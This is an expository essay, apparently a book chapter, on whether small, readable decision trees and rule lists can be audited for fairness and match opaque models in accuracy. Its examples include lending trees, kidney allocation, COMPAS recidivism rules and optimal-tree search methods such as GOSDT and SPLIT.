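Simple rules can easily exceed the limit. A checklist of ten requirements, all of which an applicant must meet, has a complexity of ten. The rule that a kidney goes to the patient favoured by most of nine factors is much more complex. Khrapchenko's bound, a standard result about logical formulas, shows that this rule needs at least $5^2 = 25$ conditions when written with "and", "or" and "not". Yet most people would understand either rule if they heard it in one sentence.

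Even if every path in a tree stays within the limit, the tree can still be hard to judge as a whole. Nemecek and colleagues limit each path to four questions, so each rule has fewer than five conditions. But a full tree of this depth has 16 rules, which contain 64 conditions when written out separately. The limit may therefore help an applicant who reads one rule but not an auditor who has to read them all.

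Experiments have not found a sharp threshold either. In Lage's study, accuracy showed no clear decline up to ten lines. Slack and colleagues suggest that people may struggle with models that need more than 100 operations. A path in a tree would reach that number after about 33 questions, far more than any proposed limit. But the figure comes from their largest neural networks, and they tested no tree or weighted sum of that size. They say they cannot tell whether people struggled because of the number of operations or because the models were neural networks.

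A lender would do better to test its tree on the people who will use it. If customers can follow their own paths but auditors can't say what the tree does with people with irregular incomes, shortening the paths would not solve the problem.

### Can people tell whether a rule is unfair?

Some of these experiments concern ethical decisions or ones close to them. Huysmans and colleagues used credit scoring, and a prediction of heart disease may affect who gets treatment. Slack and colleagues justify their tasks by giving the example of a defence lawyer who wants to check that a client's risk score is correct and argue about how a small change in the facts would alter it. But none of the experiments asked participants whether a rule was fair or tested whether they could find an unfair condition in a large tree.

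Jin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *EUCA*, came closer to the subject by interviewing 32 lay people about AI-assisted decisions in health, safety, finance and education. Participants chose and sorted cards showing twelve forms of explanation, including trees and rules, and the goals they discussed included detecting bias. Such interviews can help a designer find out what people want from an explanation, but they can't show whether people given the explanation would recognise bias in it.

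Researchers usually prevent participants from using prior knowledge, which makes this question harder to answer. Lage and colleagues did so by inventing aliens, and Slack and colleagues by replacing the features with letters. This is sensible for measuring how well people handle logic, but people cannot judge fairness without knowing what the features mean. The auditor of the mortgage lender recognised a former address as a stand-in for race because she knew the city. If the tree had labelled it "feature c", she could have traced every path correctly without noticing the problem.

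To test this, researchers could build lending trees with 4, 16 and 64 leaves, and plant a fault like tree B's reward for arrears in half of them. They would ask experienced loan officers and ordinary customers to find anything objectionable, without telling them what to look for, and count the faults found and the false alarms. A third of the participants might see the whole tree, a third only individual paths, and a third the tree with a program that compares leaves. If people who saw the whole tree found the fault at 4 leaves but missed it at 64, the auditor's advantage over someone testing an opaque system would shrink as the tree grew, even if every applicant could still follow his own path.

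## Can a tree be kept small without losing accuracy?

An auditor would probably find a fault more easily among 4 leaves than among 64, which gives a lender a reason to keep its tree small. But if the smaller tree predicts worse, the lender will make more loans that end in default and refuse more people who would have repaid. How much accuracy the tree loses, if any, depends on the data and on how the lender makes the tree small.

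### A price for every leaf

Pruning cuts back a tree after it has grown. One common method, which Leo Breiman and his colleagues introduced in 1984, puts a price on leaves. In a form that Heile, McTavish and colleagues (2026), in *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS*, use, the cost of a tree $T$ is

$$\text{cost}(T) = \text{errors}(T) + \gamma \times \text{leaves}(T).$$

The errors are the training cases that the tree gets wrong, and the penalty $\gamma$ is the number of errors an extra leaf must prevent to be worth keeping. The program compares each branch with the single leaf that could replace it, and keeps whichever has the smaller sum of errors and leaf penalties.

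In tree A, applicants at a listed address go on to two more questions. That branch has three leaves and makes no errors, so it costs $3\gamma$. A single leaf that refused all of them would cost $\gamma + 1$, because it would get A1 wrong. The branch therefore survives only if $\gamma$ is less than half an error. At a high enough price, even the address question goes:

| Rule | Leaves | Errors | Cost at γ = 0.25 | Cost at γ = 1 | Cost at γ = 4 |
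|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree A | 4 | 0 | **1** | 4 | 16 |
| Bare blacklist | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | **3** | 9 |
| Same decision for everybody | 1 | 4 | 4.25 | 5 | **8** |

With a complexity penalty of 1, tree A shrinks to only the blacklist, and A1 loses her loan. The formula gives this result whatever the reason for her approval. If the approval was a typing error, pruning has removed some noise. But if a loan officer approved her because the debts belonged to a previous tenant, pruning has removed the only part of the tree that could protect people like her.

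The penalty per leaf, $\gamma$, can settle a moral question without anyone noticing. Suppose the lender deletes the address column. A rule that approves everyone who is not in arrears has two leaves and two errors. A rule that also requires a steady income has three leaves and one error. The second rule has the lower total of errors and leaf penalties if $\gamma$ is below 1, and the first does if $\gamma$ is above 1. A small change in $\gamma$ around 1 therefore determines whether the lender accepts Dix's poor applicant with the exemplary record.

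For larger datasets, developers usually set the penalty for each leaf as a share of all cases. One value that Heile and colleagues use is 2%, so in their data on 4,966 defendants from the COMPAS records, an extra leaf must prevent about 99 errors. A group of 60 people could not get its own leaf, even if the tree misclassified all of them.

### Searching for the best small tree

Pruning removes questions, but it can't replace a badly chosen one. Greedy splitting chooses each question for its immediate gain, so it missed tree B, which is shallower than tree A. It can also miss a pattern entirely. In Bench-Capon's invented benefit, a claimant had to live near the hospital if the patient was an in-patient and far from it if not. If all four combinations are equally common, neither distance nor in-patient status gains anything by itself, and a greedy program may ask about an irrelevant fact instead.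 Babbar, McTavish and colleagues (2025) prove in *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* that on some data a greedy tree does little better than a coin toss, while their own method is almost always right.

The obvious alternative is to compare all possible trees. With $k$ yes-or-no features and at most $d$ questions on a path, a program can either stop at once or choose one of the $k$ features and put any smaller tree on each side. The number of trees is therefore

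$$N(d,k) = 1 + k \times N(d-1,\,k-1)^2, \qquad N(0,k) = 1.$$

For 20 features and a depth of four, this gives about 8.4 × 10¹⁸ trees. A computer that checked a billion trees a second would take more than 260 years to check them all.

There is probably no fast method that always finds the best tree, based on a result Laurent Hyafil and Ronald Rivest proved in 1976. They studied trees that identify an unknown object by yes-or-no tests, where the best tree is the one with the lowest average number of tests. They showed that a fast method for finding it could also solve a well-known puzzle, in which you are given a list of three-person teams and must choose some of them so that everybody is on exactly one chosen team. That puzzle is NP-complete, so a fast method for it would lead to fast methods for a huge family of other problems. Nobody has found one, and most computer scientists think none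 exists. Finding the most accurate tree of a limited size is at least as hard.

These results concern the worst case, so they don't rule out a program that is fast on most lending data. Lin, Zhong and colleagues (2020), in *Generalized and Scalable Optimal Sparse Decision Trees*, presented one, GOSDT, which adds a price per leaf to the errors and uses bounds to discard whole families of trees. The eight loan applicants show how, at a price of 1:

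1. Giving everybody the same decision costs 5, which is the cost to beat.
2. Suppose the address question comes first. The three applicants with unlisted addresses need one leaf, at a cost of 1. The five with listed addresses cost 2 if the lender refuses them all, since that leaf makes one error. Another question would need at least two leaves, which also cost 2. The best total is therefore 3.
3. Suppose arrears come first. Each of the two groups contains three applicants with one label and one with the other. A single leaf for either group costs 2, and so would any two leaves. The total is at least 4.
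4. Suppose income comes first. By the same reasoning, each group costs at least 2, so the total is again at least 4.

The program can now discard every tree that begins with arrears or income, including tree B, without growing any of them. It has also proved that the bare blacklist is optimal, but only in the sense that no other tree scores better under this formula, and a new tenant has no reason to find that persuasive.

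GOSDT also saves time by solving each group of cases only once, even if different questions lead to it. If someone stops it early, it reports how far its best tree might be from the optimum. According to *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), the best programs of this kind could then handle thousands of cases and tens of yes-or-no features within about ten minutes.

Later methods are much faster but give up some of the guarantee. Babbar and colleagues' SPLIT searches thoroughly near the top of the tree and assumes greedy choices near the leaves, where they do little harm. It is often over 100 times faster than earlier optimal methods. Heile and colleagues' PRAXIS looks for all the trees that are nearly as good as the best one. It estimates how well each partial tree would score if a quick method completed it, and drops those likely to score too poorly. On a dataset of news articles, it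 found the optimal tree in under three minutes, while an exact method took more than twenty hours. Tu and Fan (2026), in *Scaling Optimal Classification Trees via Adaptive Feature and Sample Reduction*, merge cases that look identical on a limited set of features, and report running up to 121 times as fast as the standard version of the same exact method. Their tree is optimal only for the features in that set, and the program may have left out a better feature.

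*Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees?* compared optimal and greedy trees on 109 real datasets and found that the optimal trees were on average both smaller and more accurate. Without a size limit, however, greedy trees matched or exceeded the optimal trees' accuracy as the training data grew, though they never became as small. Results from earlier studies conflicted mainly because some had limited the trees' depth and others had not. Babbar and colleagues cite average accuracy gaps of one to two percentage points, and up to ten on some datasets. A lender that has tried only a greedy program therefore doesn't know how accurate a small tree could be.

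### Dividing the problem

The best tree may still be too large for the people who need it. Sivaprasad and colleagues ran GOSDT on 2,669 patient records to predict who would develop heart disease, and it produced a tree with 19 leaves. To get smaller trees for their experiment, they divided the patients by age and sex.

Michie and his Edinburgh colleague Alen Shapiro had proposed a more thorough kind of division for the chess trees that nobody could read. In *structured induction*, an expert divides the problem into smaller questions, and divides those again if necessary. For each question, the expert supplies examples and a program learns a small tree. Each tree's answer serves as a feature in the tree above it. A lender might have one tree for whether an applicant's income is secure, another for whether past debts are a concern, and a third that combines their answers.

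Michie describes WILLARD, a system that predicted severe thunderstorms in the central United States. It had thirty modules, each containing one decision rule, in a hierarchy about four levels deep on average. Its developers used about 140 examples, fewer than five per module, out of nine million possible situations. Much of the knowledge must therefore have come from the way they divided the problem. Michie reports that WILLARD could produce a full explanation of its reasoning, and that its forecasts compared favourably with those of the national storm forecasting centre over a number of test cases.

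Michie wanted an expert to understand each rule and be able to check it mentally. An expert can do this one module at a time but may still not understand what the modules do together. The hospital's rule gives a kidney to whichever of two patients is favoured by most of nine factors, and as a single tree it has 252 leaves. A doctor could instead divide the factors into three groups of three, covering medical need, expected benefit and fairness. A small tree for each group decides which patient that group favours, and a fourth tree gives the kidney to the patient who wins at least two groups. Each tree has six leaves, so there are 24 in all.

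But this is a different rule. A patient who wins two factors in each of two groups and none in the third gets the kidney despite winning only four of the nine factors. The two rules disagree on 54 of the 512 possible patterns of answers, or about one in ten. Someone could read all four trees and approve of each without noticing that the rule had changed.

The new rule may be better. If three factors all measure how ill a patient is, counting them separately could give illness too much weight. Whether or not the rule is better, the hospital has to justify the grouping, and none of the four trees contains a reason for it. The expert must also label the intermediate cases, and no later event will show whether a patient had the stronger claim on fairness. Named parts don't necessarily make a rule easier to use, either, since Lage and colleagues found that intermediate concepts slowed readers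 down.

### Four lines against the COMPAS score

The best-known evidence that a short rule can match an opaque system comes from predictions of reoffending. Elaine Angelino and colleagues developed CORELS, a forerunner of GOSDT that finds the best short list of rules under a price per rule. Cynthia Rudin, who worked on both programs, uses this list from *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2018) in her argument against opaque models:

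- If the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
- Otherwise, if the defendant is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

On records from Broward County, Florida, this list was about as accurate as the COMPAS score, which comes with a questionnaire of more than 130 items. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid reached a similar result in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (2018). Their weighted sum of two features, age and number of prior convictions, was right about 67% of the time, compared with about 65% for COMPAS.

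The list is short enough for a reader to see its faults. It predicts no arrest for a woman of 20 with three prior offences, but an arrest for a woman of 22 with the same record. It also treats young men differently from young women, which a court might not allow. A defence lawyer could raise both objections after reading the list for a minute, but could not do so if the score were secret.

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models*, Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable models must be less accurate. When the features are meaningful and well organised, she writes, complex and simple models often perform about equally well. She adds that people who can read a model may find and correct mistakes in the data, which could make the next version more accurate.

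COMPAS is a weak benchmark, however. Matching it with four lines shows that its secrecy did not make it more accurate, but a better opaque model might still be more accurate than the four lines. Nemecek and colleagues used XGBoost, a program that adds up the answers of many trees, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones. On COMPAS data it was over 68% accurate, while a greedy tree with at most four questions on a path was just under 67% accurate. The difference is small, but for 10,000 defendants the tree would make more than 100 additional wrong predictions.

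### Why unpredictable outcomes favour short rules

In *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2022), Lesia Semenova, Cynthia Rudin and Ronald Parr explain why simple models so often do well. The models whose accuracy is close to the best form the Rashomon set. If this set is large, and simple models are spread widely enough among all the possible models, at least one simple model is likely to be in it. They also found that when the set was large, very different learning methods tended to be about equally accurate. So if a lender tries several methods on its data and they all score about the same, it has good reason to look for a short rule.

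Heile and colleagues cite estimates from this work that even large sets contain only about 10⁻³⁷% of the possible trees. Good simple rules may exist but be hard to find, which is why the faster search programs matter.

In *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023), Semenova, Rudin, Parr and Harry Chen link the argument to noise in outcomes. Noise makes complicated models less reliable on new cases, so developers who test their models properly end up choosing from simpler kinds. Among these simpler models, a larger share performs almost as well as the best one.

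A short calculation shows another way in which noise helps. Suppose that even the best possible rule is wrong about each person with probability $\eta$, because nobody can foresee an illness or a lost job. A simpler rule gives the opposite answer for a share $d$ of people. For those people, the best rule is right with probability $1-\eta$ and the simple one with probability $\eta$, so the simple rule loses

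$$d\,(1 - 2\eta)$$

in accuracy. If the simple rule treats 10% of people differently, the loss is:

| Chance that the best rule is wrong | Accuracy lost by the simple rule |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10 percentage points |
| 20% | 6 percentage points |
| 33% | about 3 percentage points |
| 45% | 1 percentage point |

Predictions of reoffending are near the third row. But in every row, the simple rule treats the same 10% of people differently from the complicated one, and those decisions matter just as much when outcomes are harder to predict. A lender that replaces a complicated rule with a simple one and loses almost no accuracy may still be reversing its decision about one applicant in ten, and should look at who those applicants are.

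Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022) tested accuracy and understanding in *It's Just Not That Simple*, using data from two areas of public policy. They found no direct trade-off between accuracy and understanding, which supports Rudin. But people did not understand the readable models any better than the opaque ones, as measured partly by asking them to predict a model's answer or name its most important feature. The researchers suggest that readable models have weaknesses of their own, and that extra information about a model may confuse people.

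This result weakens the case for choosing a tree just because it is a tree. The two kinds of model still differ, though, because a tree's path shows the steps that led to the decision, even if the reader finds them confusing.

### The strongest opaque models for tables

Opaque models have also improved since Rudin made her claim. *Accurate Predictions on Small Data with a Tabular Foundation Model* (2025), by Noah Hollmann and colleagues, presents TabPFN, a neural network trained on millions of artificial tables so that it can make predictions from a new table without further training. On datasets of up to 10,000 cases, TabPFN did better in 2.8 seconds than a combination of the strongest earlier methods did after four hours of tuning. *TabICLv2* (2026), by Jingang Qu and colleagues, reports that a newer network of this type, without any tuning, did better than a tuned successor of TabPFN on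 two large collections of datasets.

These results matter to lenders and hospitals, many of which have tables of about this size. But the published scores can make the advantage look larger than it is. With default settings, TabPFN scored 0.939 and the best of the older methods 0.752, on a scale that sets the worst method on each dataset to 0 and the best to 1. If the methods' accuracies on a dataset range only from 80% to 81%, the worst still scores 0 and the best 1. These studies also mainly compare opaque models with each other, so a lender can't learn from them how much accuracy it would lose by using a tree with 16 leaves.

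Sven Kruschel and colleagues compared readable models with opaque ones more directly in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (2025), and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and readability across 20 datasets. However, their readable models were additive, which means they fit a separate curve for each feature's effect, like the model in which Caruana's doctors could edit the effect of asthma. A lender that can't find an accurate small tree may therefore still find another kind of readable model. In the choices between kidney patients, for example, a tally of points did better than a tree.

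The most defensible version of Rudin's claim is that a lender should not assume a small tree is less accurate without measuring the difference. The loss in accuracy is often a percentage point or two, and sometimes nothing, when there are a few meaningful features and outcomes are hard to predict, as in bail and much of consumer credit. It may be much larger when hundreds of features interact and a good model can predict outcomes almost perfectly. *Fast Sparse Decision Tree Optimization via Reference Ensembles* (2021) shows how a developer might find the point where extra size stops helping. On COMPAS data and a set of credit applications, larger trees from a commercial program fitted the training cases better but appeared to do no better on new ones.

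### Photographs and letters

Small trees lose accuracy on images and text because the raw features mean little by themselves. A medical scan of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels has a million features, and a tree with 16 leaves can use at most 15 of them. A patient cannot dispute a rule such as "this pixel is darker than that shade of grey", and if the patient moves slightly, the same rule applies to a different part of the body. Neural networks do far better because they learn to combine pixels into edges, textures and shapes.

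Text has the same problem. "I have never missed a payment" and "I have missed every payment" both contain "missed". A tree that tests for single words needs many tests to tell these sentences apart, and more for every other way of saying the same thing, whereas a language model can use the whole sentence.

Rudin has also worked on readable models for images. *This Looks Like That* (2019), which she wrote with Chaofan Chen and others, describes a network that compares parts of a picture with parts of its training images. It can show a birdwatcher which wing in the training images it matched to the one in her photograph. But a neural network still calculates the resemblance, so the birdwatcher may not be able to tell whether the match was based on colour, shape or lighting.

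A lender could also use a language model to answer questions about applicants' letters, record the answers in a table, and learn a small tree from that table. One question in the tree might be "Does the letter show a willingness to repay?" Everyone could read that question, but an applicant who got the answer "no" would still face a judgment that nobody at the lender could explain.
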